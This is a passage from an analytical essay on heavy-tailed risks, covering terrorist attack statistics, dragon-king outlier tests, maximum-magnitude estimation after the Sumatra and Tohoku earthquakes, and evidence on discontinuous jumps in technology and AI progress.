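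Schoenberg (2013) compares attacks with earthquakes, which come in clusters, and notes that sizes can follow a power law whether or not the events are independent. Later studies support clustering. *A Bayesian Approach to Modelling Fine-Scale Spatial Dynamics of Non-State Terrorism* (Python, Illian and colleagues, 2016) found that lethal attacks make others more likely nearby and soon afterwards. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (Patel, Shand and colleagues, 2021) models each attack as raising the rate of later ones, and describes casualties with a mixture of distributions instead of a single one.

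Clustering can change the forecast even if the average number of attacks stays the same. Clauset and Woodard's fitted power law implies an average of 0.38 attacks as large as 11 September in forty years. If such attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 32%. If they always came in pairs, the average number of pairs would be 0.19 and the chance of at least one pair would be 17%, but a second attack would almost certainly follow the first. Real clustering is much weaker than this, and the evidence for it comes mostly from smaller attacks.

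Clauset and Woodard reply that their method could handle dependence if someone established its form. They find it more puzzling that the worldwide distribution is so smooth when individual conflicts differ so much.

### Sornette's dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette proposed in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) that the largest events in many systems are bigger than a power law predicts. A power law suggests that one mechanism produces events of all sizes, so that a great earthquake starts like a small one but keeps growing. Sornette called the outsized events dragon kings and attributed them to an additional mechanism, such as a feedback that amplifies an event once it passes a certain size. If he is right, warning signs might precede a dragon king, but they would not precede an ordinary draw from a power law.

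Pisarenko and Sornette devised two tests for such events. The DK-test takes the logarithms of the sizes and measures the gaps between neighbouring values. Under a power law, the gap between the k-th largest value and the next largest has mean 1/(kα), so multiplying each gap by k puts them on the same scale. The test then compares the top gap with the average of the rescaled gaps below it, and the result doesn't depend on α. The U-test fits a power law to the data without the suspected dragon kings, then calculates the chance that the largest value would be at least as large as the one observed.

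With α = 1.4, the two tests give different results for 11 September. The DK-test gives the 9% calculated at the start of this section, just inside the 10% cut-off that Pisarenko and Sornette use. The U-test gives 32%, well outside it. If the tail were steeper, with an exponent of 3, the DK-test would give a 0.6% chance of so large a gap.

Pisarenko and Sornette's examples, the sizes of cities, show the same sensitivity. The Paris urban area is a dragon king by the DK-test (p = 0.007) but not by the U-test (p = 0.14). There were no dragon kings among the 39 largest urban areas in the United States, but when they compared only the top 14, New York, Los Angeles and Chicago all qualified under the DK-test. They suggest defining a dragon king relative to a stated number of smaller events. They tested the cities of 13 countries, so with a 10% cut-off one or two should look like dragon kings by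 chance.

Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, measured how often outlier tests succeed. They added one outlier to simulated data and allowed false alarms 10% of the time. The best test found a large outlier in a sample of 50 69% of the time. It found a more modest outlier in a sample of 15 only 30% of the time, so a negative result in such a small sample would be very weak evidence against an outlier. If the ordinary events had a heavier tail than the test assumed, the false alarm rate could reach 30–50%, and with 30 observations a check of the assumed distribution would often miss the mistake.

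One of their applications is inconsistent with its own figures. They fitted a power law with α = 1.05 to epidemics since 1960 that killed more than 300 people, then reported that a 1947 cholera outbreak in Egypt, which killed 10,276, was an outlier (p = 0.002). But that power law predicts about four epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths in a sample of 168.

Nuclear accidents are a better case because there is a plausible mechanism for an outlier, in that a release of radiation above some level may become uncontrollable. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents and incidents, and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for almost 60% of the total cost. That share alone is weak evidence of an outlier, because they estimate α at about 0.55 for accidents after 1980, and with a tail that heavy the largest event should typically account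 for around 45% of the total.

The evidence for a separate mechanism comes mainly from the amount of radiation released. By that measure, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the Soviet accident at Kyshtym form a cluster above the rest. Wheatley and Sornette ran four tests on the 15 largest releases and got p-values of 0.01, 0.015, 0.13 and 0.48. They trust the first test, which fits a separate group of extreme events, because it performed best on clustered outliers in their simulations. The choice is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the cluster.

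The forecasts also vary. The 2015 analysis gave a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A later summary by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, based on 216 events, put the period at 60 to 150 years.

Sornette and Ouillon (2012), who support the dragon-king idea, call the field "very delicate and difficult" in *Dragon-kings*, partly because data are scarce. The statistical case for calling 11 September a dragon king rests on a single gap, and a test can't show from one event whether a feedback produced it. Investigators could look for a mechanism directly, for example by comparing how the hijackers planned the attack with how other groups planned smaller ones.

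Later attacks can also help show whether the attack of 11 September was an outlier. A power law with α = 1.4 predicts about three attacks with between 1,000 and 2,749 deaths for every larger one, whereas a separate mechanism that produces only giant attacks could leave that range nearly empty. The RAND-MIPT record contained no attacks in that range up to 2007. Since then there have been at least two, at Camp Speicher in 2014 and in Israel on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people.

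## What did the great earthquakes of 2004 and 2011 change?

Twice in seven years, seismologists had to decide how much to learn from a single giant earthquake. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake of about magnitude 9.1 off Sumatra caused a tsunami that devastated coasts around the Indian Ocean. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan caused another tsunami, and nearly 20,000 people died. Both earthquakes were much larger than most seismologists had expected on those coasts. But seismologists could compare them with thousands of smaller earthquakes, and they had a simple law for how often earthquakes of each size occur.

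### A power law that has to end

The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the number N of earthquakes with a magnitude of at least m:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

The constant b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Magnitude is itself a logarithmic scale, and each step means about 32 times as much energy (10^1.5). An energy 32 times as large is therefore ten times as rare, which is a power law:

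P(energy > x) ∝ x^(−2b/3)

The tail exponent α is 2b/3, or about 2/3. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, estimated 0.61 for the zone that runs from Japan to Kamchatka, using earthquakes from before the 2011 disaster. (They worked with seismic moment, the product of the fault's area, its average slip and the stiffness of the rock, which is roughly proportional to energy.)

With α below 1, the distribution has no finite mean. Earthquakes one magnitude higher are a tenth as common but release 32 times as much energy each, so together they release about three times as much. If the power law held at every magnitude, the total energy would be infinite. But the slow movement of tectonic plates supplies only a limited amount of energy each year, so the power law must end somewhere.

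Seismologists model the end of the power law with either a maximum magnitude that no earthquake can exceed or a taper. The taper multiplies the power law by e^(−x/c), where x is an earthquake's size and c is the size at the "corner magnitude". Earthquakes at the corner magnitude are 37% as common as the power law alone implies, and larger ones quickly become much rarer.

### How far two earthquakes moved the cutoff

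After the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, Main, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of the Sumatran mega-earthquake*, asked whether earthquakes that large still follow the Gutenberg–Richter line or show a cutoff. Bell, Naylor and Main (2013), in *Convergence of the frequency-size distribution of global earthquakes*, extended the analysis to July 2012. They took the worldwide catalogue of earthquakes above magnitude 5.75 since 1977 and refitted the power law, with and without a taper, as the catalogue grew.

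| Catalogue ends | Estimated corner magnitude | Model with the better score |
|---|---|---|
| Just before Sumatra | 8.0 | With a taper |
| After Sumatra | 8.6 | Without a taper |
| After Tohoku | 9.0 | Without a taper |

The two earthquakes raised the estimated corner magnitude by one unit, which is a 32-fold increase in energy. The estimated exponent had been stable since about 1990 and hardly changed, because it depends mostly on the many moderate earthquakes.

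The score in the table is the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Just before Sumatra it favoured the taper by 8 points, or odds of roughly 55 to 1. After Tohoku it favoured the plain power law by 4 points, or about 7 to 1. The later result is weaker support for an endless power law than it seems, because the tapered model can always fit at least as well by placing the taper at a magnitude too high to have a visible effect. It can score worse only because of the penalty for its extra parameter. By then the data no longer showed where the taper was, and the confidence interval for the corner magnitude had no upper limit.

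Bell and colleagues still think the earlier taper was real. They simulated 10,000 catalogues from a power law without a taper, and the score favoured a taper as strongly as it had in the real catalogue before Sumatra in only one of them. They think the world catalogue mixes regions with different upper limits, that many of these regions have not yet had their largest earthquake, and that Sumatra was the first of the giants from a region with a higher limit. The simulation probably makes the evidence for a real taper look stronger than it is, because they already knew that Sumatra had ended the period when the data favoured one.

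The catalogue's 1977 starting date is a bigger problem. A corner magnitude of 8.0 would make a magnitude 9 earthquake about 50 trillion times rarer than the power law implies, yet Kamchatka, Chile and Alaska all had earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more between 1952 and 1964. Bell and colleagues chose that date because measurements since then are more consistent, but a forecaster who relied on that catalogue alone would have ignored the best evidence about the largest earthquakes.

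### Why a catalogue cannot reveal the maximum

Suppose a region has had ten earthquakes above magnitude 7, all of them below 8, and b is 1. If there were no upper limit, each would have had a 90% chance of staying below 8, and the chance of all ten doing so would have been 35%. If the limit were 8, all ten would certainly have stayed below it. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 2.9 in favour of a limit of 8 over no limit, and 1.4 in favour of a limit of 8.5 over no limit.

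In general, take N earthquakes above magnitude m₀ and a proposed limit M no lower than the largest of them. The likelihood of M, relative to having no limit, is

[1 − 10^(−b(M − m₀))]^(−N)

As M rises, this falls towards 1 rather than zero, so the data never rule out very high limits. Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) worked out the consequences for Bayesian estimates in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*. If every limit is considered equally likely at the start, the resulting "distribution" has an infinite total and can't be used. Imposing a highest conceivable limit makes the total finite, but the answer then depends on that choice. A well-informed starting belief doesn't help much either, because the data hardly change it until an extreme earthquake occurs and rules out every limit below its own size.

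*Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues, 2014) applies its title question to Japan, which has perhaps the best earthquake record in the world. The record contains 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 from the year 684 to 2012. Even if there were no upper limit, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 180 exceeded magnitude 9. An engineer designing a nuclear power station might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly trusting a limit. Meeting that standard would require about 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit below the limit, and Japan had 35.

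In 2011, Holschneider and colleagues recommended replacing the maximum possible magnitude with the largest earthquake expected in a stated period, which a catalogue can constrain. Even this estimate becomes speculative far beyond the data. Kagan and Jackson extrapolated two tapered magnitude distributions that both fit the record. An earthquake of magnitude 10 or more would occur somewhere in the world every 475 years on average under one and every 1,750 years under the other, so the chance of at least one in a century is 19% or 6%.

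The exponent depends much less on the largest events, at least with a suitable method. In *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) estimated α for the number of deaths in the 125 earthquakes that killed 1,000 or more people between 1900 and 2014, then removed the ten deadliest and estimated it again. Both estimates were between 0.25 and 0.3.

But their method is a version of the Hill estimator that assumes some of the largest values may be missing and estimates how many. The ordinary Hill estimator would have given a different α, since by their formula, removing the top 10 of 125 values from an exact power law raises its estimate by about 28%. The stability shows that the correction is consistent, not that the deadliest earthquakes are irrelevant. The method also estimated that 15 to 20 extreme events were missing even from the full list. That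 many catastrophes have not gone unrecorded, so the tail of deaths more likely bends downwards at the top. Only very large events can show where a power law ends, although smaller ones can be used to estimate its slope.

### Should Tohoku have surprised anyone?

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) describes how Japan's official forecasters divided the offshore trench, where one plate slides beneath another, into segments that they assumed would not break together. They gave a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off one part of the Tohoku coast within 30 years and expected nothing much above magnitude 8. Sea walls up to 10 metres high protected many towns. In March 2011 five segments broke at once, and the tsunami went over the walls.

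The local record and a theory both seemed to support the forecast. In 1980 two seismologists, Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori, compared the largest known earthquakes at trenches around the world. Magnitude 9 earthquakes appeared only where the sinking plate was younger than 80 million years and moved faster than 50 millimetres a year. This made physical sense, because a young, buoyant plate and fast movement should press the two plates together more firmly. The plate off Tohoku is old, so its trench seemed safe from earthquakes that large.

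The 2004 Sumatra earthquake should have ended that theory. By the 1980 pattern, Sumatra's trench could produce an earthquake of at most about magnitude 8. The correlation disappeared once researchers included the 2004 earthquake, better measurements of plate speed and new evidence of prehistoric earthquakes. It had arisen because giant earthquakes are rare and the record was short. Earthquakes like the one in 2004 happen about 500 years apart at Sumatra, while seismograms good enough to measure them go back only to about 1950. By 2007, some researchers had concluded that many or all such trenches could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake, but the Japanese map still did not reflect this in 2011.

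Kagan and Jackson think a simple statistical test would have rejected the official maximum magnitude, which they put at about 7.7. Earthquakes from 1977 to 2010 across the whole zone from Japan to Kamchatka gave a best estimate of 8.7 for the corner magnitude. The 95% range started at about 8.2 and had no upper limit.

To find the upper end, they used the energy budget. The speed of the plates and the area of the fault determine how much seismic moment builds up each year. Moderate earthquakes show how frequent each size is. The remaining unknown is how large the biggest earthquakes must be for the budget to balance. For a power law that stops at a maximum moment,

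moment released per year ∝ (rate of moderate earthquakes) × (maximum moment)^(1−α)

With α at 2/3, the last exponent is 1/3, so if the plates supply twice as much, the maximum has to be eight times as large, or 0.6 higher in magnitude. Kagan and Jackson obtained corner magnitudes of 9.0 to 9.7 and found no statistically significant differences among 18 subduction zones, the regions where one plate sinks beneath another. By similar reasoning, they estimated that a magnitude 9 earthquake occurs off Tohoku every 300 to 400 years. If the average interval is 350 years, the chance of one in any 30-year period is about 8%, which is far too high to ignore when building a sea wall.

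The case for pooling is that each zone's own record was too short to show whether it could produce a magnitude 9. If each of the 18 zones had one about every 350 years, only about five zones should have had one in 110 years of instrumental records, and five did. This calculation is rough because the zones differ in length and speed, but it means that the lack of a magnitude 9 in the other thirteen was little evidence that they were safe. Tohoku was even in the same zone as Kamchatka, which had a magnitude 9 in 1952.

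Pooling did not always work. The 1980 pattern came from comparing trenches around the world, and it failed because it sorted a handful of giant earthquakes by two variables. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), a companion paper by Kagan and Jackson, reports that a purely statistical estimate from worldwide data had put the global maximum at about magnitude 8.3. Kagan and Jackson's earlier energy budgets for subduction zones gave 8.5 to 8.7, with a margin of 0.3, because they had assumed a narrower fault and less stiff rock. A combined estimate published in 2004 gave 9.6. Forecasters therefore needed more than a few decades of data from many regions. They also needed records of older giant earthquakes or a reliable energy budget.

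The budget depends on how much of the plates' movement happens in earthquakes, because some of it can happen slowly without causing any. Before 2011, many seismologists thought this slow movement explained the absence of giant earthquakes off Tohoku. But satellite measurements from the decade before the disaster indicated that strain was building up, and sand deposits showed that a great tsunami had struck in 869. With a return period of 350 years, there would be only about a 4% chance of the 1,142 years from 869 to 2011 passing without a comparable earthquake. Kagan and Jackson reply that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large. Other estimates of the return period are longer, at 880 or 1,000 years.

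Kagan and Jackson's common limit also conflicts with Bell and colleagues' view that regions have different limits. Finding no significant difference among 18 imprecise estimates doesn't prove that the limits are equal, and if we can't determine the maximum for Japan, we can't determine it for each of the other zones. Still, pooling the zones is a better starting point than the local record. A planner who had allowed for a magnitude 9 on every major trench, and used local evidence to adjust its expected frequency, would have been less wrong in both 2004 and 2011.

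Researchers disagreed about whether Tohoku discredited the hazard maps. The critic Robert Geller pointed out that since 1979 the Japanese earthquakes that killed ten or more people had all struck places with relatively low forecast hazard, and he wanted to discard the methods behind the map. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, objected that the critics confused the occurrence of earthquakes with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake. Across a whole country, strong shaking should sometimes occur in places where it was forecast to be unlikely. This defence is weaker for Tohoku because the forecast had left out the type of earthquake that occurred.

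Japan's revised map raised the estimated hazard on the east and west coasts. Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015), in *Bayes and BOGSAT*, warn that a revision like this can fit the past better but predict the future worse, particularly if the next such earthquake is centuries away and the map covers only decades. (BOGSAT stands for "bunch of guys sitting around a table", which is how experts settle many of a map's inputs.) The three recommend that mapmakers state their uncertainty beforehand, so that others can judge whether a revision is larger than that uncertainty justifies.

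### Did giant earthquakes become more frequent?

Some seismologists suspected that the world had entered a more dangerous period. *The Recent Rate of Great Earthquakes*, a 2011 conference paper, counted five earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more since 2004, compared with 11 from 1900 to 2004. At the earlier rate, the chance of five in seven years would be about 1 in 1,000.

That figure is misleading because large earthquakes trigger others nearby, so the five were not independent, and because people chose the period for containing so many. To account for triggering, Shearer and Stark (2012), in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, removed every earthquake that followed a larger one within three years and 1,000 kilometres. This removed two of the five, the Sumatra earthquakes of 2005 and 2007. They then gave the remaining earthquakes random dates within the 111 years,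 repeated this 100,000 times, and counted how often a similar pattern appeared.

| Pattern in the record | Chance if the rate is constant |
|---|---|
| 9 of the 75 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more within about six years | 85% |
| 3 of the 16 of magnitude 8.5 or more within about six years | 97% |
| 3 of the 6 of magnitude 8.8 or more within about six years | 14% |
| None of magnitude 8.5 or more for about 40 years (1965–2004) | 1.3% |

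The cluster that caused the alarm was not unusual. Even the 14% figure comes from a threshold that Shearer and Stark set at the size of the 2010 Chile earthquake to make the cluster look as striking as possible. The long quiet period before it is odder, but that too was noticed only after the fact. To measure the effect of such hindsight, Shearer and Stark generated 1,000 random catalogues and searched each for its most surprising cluster. In 74% of the catalogues they found one with a nominal probability below 5%, and in 30% they found one below 1%.

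Michael (2011), in *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes*, reached the same conclusion with three other kinds of test: for extra earthquakes after each giant one, for irregular gaps between earthquakes, and for periods with an unusual share of the total energy. After removing local aftershocks, Michael found that a constant rate could explain all the remaining data, and so recommended estimating the risk from the longest possible record.

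But failing to detect a change is weak evidence if the test would probably have missed it. In *Are megaquakes clustered?*, Daub, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2012) tested the earthquake record without removing aftershocks. Aftershocks certainly cluster, yet above magnitude 7.3 the tests could not distinguish the record from a random one. They could also miss other real clustering among the largest earthquakes.

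Dimer de Oliveira (2012), in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, simulated 110-year catalogues in which, about three times a century, the rate of large earthquakes jumped tenfold for 15 years. A standard test of the gaps between earthquakes, similar to one of Michael's, detected this clustering only about 40% of the time. Another test detected it about 20% of the time, and the best one 70–80%, partly because it assumed a known long-term rate.

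With a 5% false alarm rate, a test finds no clustering in 95% of random catalogues, and the standard test finds none in 60% of the clustered ones. A negative result therefore favours a constant rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1, or about 4 to 1 with the best test. Shearer and Stark base their conclusion partly on physics. Smaller earthquakes had not become more common after 2004, and nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism that would affect only the largest ones. The two write that estimates of the risk had changed but there was no evidence that the risk itself had. They acknowledge some doubt, because another analysis of subduction zones puts the long-term rate of magnitude 9 earthquakes at only one to three a century, compared with the five observed since 1900.

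The seismologist Charles Bufe took the opposite side in 2011. Live Science's *Are We in an Age of Great Earthquakes?* quotes Bufe giving a better than 50% chance of another magnitude 9 within "the next decade or so". None came in the following ten years, and the largest earthquake through July 2025 was the magnitude 8.8 that struck Kamchatka that month. But a constant rate of five a century, the average, already implied a 39% chance of at least one in a decade, so the two forecasts differed little. If Bufe meant a chance just above one half, a decade without a magnitude 9 was only slightly more than 1.2 times as likely under the constant rate as under Bufe's forecast.

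### Forecasts fixed in advance

The best-known earthquake prediction in the United States was more specific. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985 the US Geological Survey endorsed a forecast that the next would come around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would happen before 1993. Scientists filled the area with instruments, but the earthquake didn't come until September 2004, and it came without clear warning signs.

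The forecasters got the place and size about right, but their time window was too narrow. Earlier gaps between the earthquakes had ranged from 12 to 32 years, and the forecasters had treated the 12-year gap as an anomaly, which made the rest look almost regular. If such earthquakes struck at random, once every 22 years on average, about one gap in six would last at least 38 years, as this one did. Still, the forecast gave a date, so it clearly failed.

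One prediction for one fault takes decades to test, so seismologists moved to forecasts that cover many places at once. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment (RELM) divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells. Before 2006 began, each research group had to submit the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more that it expected in each cell and magnitude range over the next five years. The organisers also fixed the official catalogue and the scoring rules beforehand. If a group forecast λ earthquakes in a cell and n occurred, the cell contributed

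n ln λ − λ − ln(n!)

to its score. This is the logarithm of the probability that a Poisson forecast gave to the result. A group gains by putting a high λ where earthquakes happen and loses by putting it everywhere, and the difference between two groups' totals is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their models.

Thirty-one earthquakes occurred by the end of 2010. The best forecast overall, by Agnès Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, was mostly a smoothed map of past earthquakes, including ones as small as magnitude 2. The scoring formula treats the 31 earthquakes as independent, but 17 of them belonged to a single sequence around a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico, so the result rested on less evidence than 31 independent earthquakes would provide.

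The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has continued this work since 2007, with experiments worldwide and in California, Italy, Japan and New Zealand specifically. One result shows why the models must be fixed before the test period begins. After RELM, researchers combined the winning forecast with others, and several of the combinations fitted the 2006–2010 earthquakes significantly better than the winner alone. José Bayona and colleagues then scored 16 of the combinations on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 to 2020, and none was significantly better than the original winner.

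The features of the best forecasting models also depend on the region. In 2024 Pablo Iturrieta and colleagues reported that, in a ten-year test in Italy, the best models used more than a century of earthquake records and information about known faults. In 2025 CSEP researchers published a decade of next-day forecasts for California. Developers can now compare new models with these forecasts, which were already fixed when the earthquakes happened.

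These experiments get quick results because moderate earthquakes are common. Forecasts of giant earthquakes take far longer to test, even when the test region is the whole world. If the true rate of magnitude 9 earthquakes is five a century, a hundred years of observations would typically favour that rate over two a century by only about 5 to 1.

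## Is progress in AI heavy-tailed?

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike floods, attacks and earthquakes, which can be measured in cubic metres, deaths and energy. The choice of unit alone can determine whether the tail is heavy.

### The same jumps in different units

Suppose each new frontier model beats the trend in time horizon, and its lead, measured in the natural logarithm of the horizon, follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.5. On that scale the tail is thin. Call the lead X. The model's horizon is then M = e^X times what the trend predicted, and

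P(M > m) = P(X > ln m) = e^(−2 ln m) = m^−2

This is a power law with α = 2. As in the Hill estimator, α is one divided by the mean of log M. If the trend predicted ten hours, the excess over the trend is 10(M − 1) hours, which has the same exponent far out in the tail.

Jumps measured in months of earlier progress behave like jumps measured in the logarithm. If horizons double every seven months, a lead of 0.5 in the logarithm is worth about five months. Jumps of at least one year then average about a year and five months, and jumps of at least two years average about two years and five months. In hours, models that at least quadruple the predicted horizon multiply it by eight on average, and models that multiply it by at least 100 multiply it by 200 on average.

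If the leads in log horizon were normally distributed instead, the horizons would be log-normal, which is heavy-tailed but not a power law. If the leads followed a power law, the horizons in hours would have a tail heavier than any power law. Percentage scores on a benchmark cannot be heavy-tailed because they cannot exceed 100%.

Whether AI progress is heavy-tailed depends on the unit. Measured in hours, it almost certainly is, but this adds little to the fact that time horizons grow by multiplication. It is harder to tell whether jumps are heavy-tailed when measured in index points or in months of earlier progress.

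### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the largest collection of technological jumps measured in this way. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconducting.

The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora and their own contacts, and offered a reward for them. Discover magazine reported that a strong example would earn $50 to $500. They also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then chose measures they could find data for, and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

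AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of the calculation. A measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. It has now reached 800. At the old pace, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers decided by eye whether each earlier trend was linear or exponential and when it began. They called a jump robust if it clearly broke from an established trend.

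Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 20 (53%) had a jump of some kind worth more than ten years. Ten events produced all the robust jumps of more than a century:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
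| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | about 500 |
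| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) leaves the distribution of step sizes as an open question, but its published counts allow a rough estimate. The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including those that weren't robust, and 39 of them were of more than a hundred years. If jump sizes follow a power law, the tail exponent is α = log₁₀(88/39), or about 0.35. Since this is below 1, the mean would be infinite.

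Much of that heaviness probably comes from measuring jumps in years of earlier progress. The size of a jump in years is the gain divided by the earlier pace, and many old technologies had hardly improved for centuries. If the earlier pace can be arbitrarily close to zero, the chance that a jump exceeds x years falls roughly as 1/x, which is a power law with α = 1, even if every gain is the same size.

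The assumed shape of the trend affects the size of a jump, measured in years of progress, just as much. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump represents 3 million years of progress on a linear trend but about 5,600 on an exponential one, which is close to AI Impacts' own figure. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that fitted earlier warships better.

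Two of the 38 trends concern AI (chess ratings and error rates in an image recognition contest). Neither had a ten-year jump, but a jump that size would be enormous in AI. If time horizons double every seven months, a single model would need a time horizon about 145,000 times longer than the trend predicts. A chess program that was four years ahead of its trend in 2008 fell short of the ten-year threshold, and Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month jump would have been far too small. The absence of ten-year jumps is therefore almost no evidence about jumps of the size now in dispute.

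The study is more useful for explaining how jumps arise. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were far faster than ships, so years of steady progress appeared in the record all at once. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace points out that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Scores on an AI benchmark that requires several skills together could jump for the same reason, when the last of those skills becomes good enough.

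Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress. Fifteen trends had such changes, and in fourteen of them at least one change coincided with a jump. This is the chance of a jump given a change of pace, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the chance of a change of pace given a jump. The 88 jumps occurred in twenty trends, so changes of pace could have accompanied jumps in as many as 70% of the trends with jumps, but as few as 16% of the jumps. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

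### Correcting for the choice of trends

AI Impacts treats its 32% as a loose upper bound because its researchers went looking for jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by starting from 50 technologies in a list on the history of technology, compiled by Wikipedia editors who had no particular interest in jumps. Relying mostly on the Wikipedia article about each technology, Sempere judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had big discontinuities.

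Sempere then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which leaves 4 in 50, or about 8%. The guess is reasonable, since 10 of the 29 events behind AI Impacts' jumps of more than a century passed that test. Sempere rounded this up to 10%, and also gave a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all.

The correction also has weaknesses. An encyclopedia's list favours inventions that changed the world, and someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. The entries also range from condoms to all of robotics, and a broad field has many more places for a jump to occur. One reader suggested that AI is one of the broad fields and should have a higher starting figure. Sempere adjusted the figure for AI to 30%, with a 2% chance of a jump each year if AI has one at all, based on forecasting experience rather than a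 calculation.

Even an agreed historical rate would be hard to apply to AI, because nobody knows whether jumps depend on time or on the number of attempts. AI Impacts found about one large robust jump per thousand years in each trend, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If frontier AI has ten releases a year and each counts as a data point, the yearly chance of such a jump is 0.1% using the rate per year and 13% using the rate per data point.

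Some trends are also much more prone to jumps than others. If the 88 jumps had been spread evenly at random over the 38 trends, about four trends would have had none, but 18 had none. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and everything else averaged 0.7. A builder can push one feature to an extreme by accepting a product that is worse in other ways. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was so inaccurate that it could barely hit a target the size of a city. An AI developer can similarly train a model for one benchmark. Raising overall capability this way is much harder, so the lower rate is probably the better starting point for an index of many benchmarks.

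### How unequal are innovations?

The sizes of individual innovations give better evidence of heavy tails. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (2004; journal version 2007), Silverberg and Verspagen applied the Hill estimator and related methods to patents. They estimated α at about 0.7 for financial returns, such as Harvard's licence income and the values that patent holders reported, and between 3 and 5 for citations from later patents.

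With α = 0.7, innovations worth ten times as much are a fifth as common, so each tenfold range of value contains about twice as much total value as the range below it. With α = 4, they are a ten-thousandth as common. Both exponents could describe the same inventions if value rose roughly as the sixth power of citations. The difference between them would then again be a matter of units.

The shape of the tail is less certain. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports that the returns on new drugs are compatible with a power law with an exponent of about 2/3. In a sample of about 800 valuable patents, however, it reports that a log-normal distribution fitted best and that a power law clearly did not fit the sample as a whole. Unlike a power law with an exponent of 2/3, a log-normal distribution has a finite mean. Silverberg and Verspagen also found that most of each distribution looked log-normal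 and only the far tail was heavier.

The economist Robin Hanson has used citations to argue that AI research is no lumpier than other research, meaning that its progress is no more concentrated in a few large gains. Around 2008 he debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single AI system to pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky later offered as evidence AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all earlier Go programs in 2017 without studying human games. Hanson (2018), in *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, replied that one big research gain should change the estimated distribution of gains only slightly, just as one big earthquake or the attacks of 11 September should only slightly change the estimated distribution of earthquakes or terrorist attacks, though two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

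Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most fields have nearly the same distribution. If machine learning progressed in unusually large lumps, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and Hanson expected that they were not. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was no larger than other lumps in 70 years of computing.

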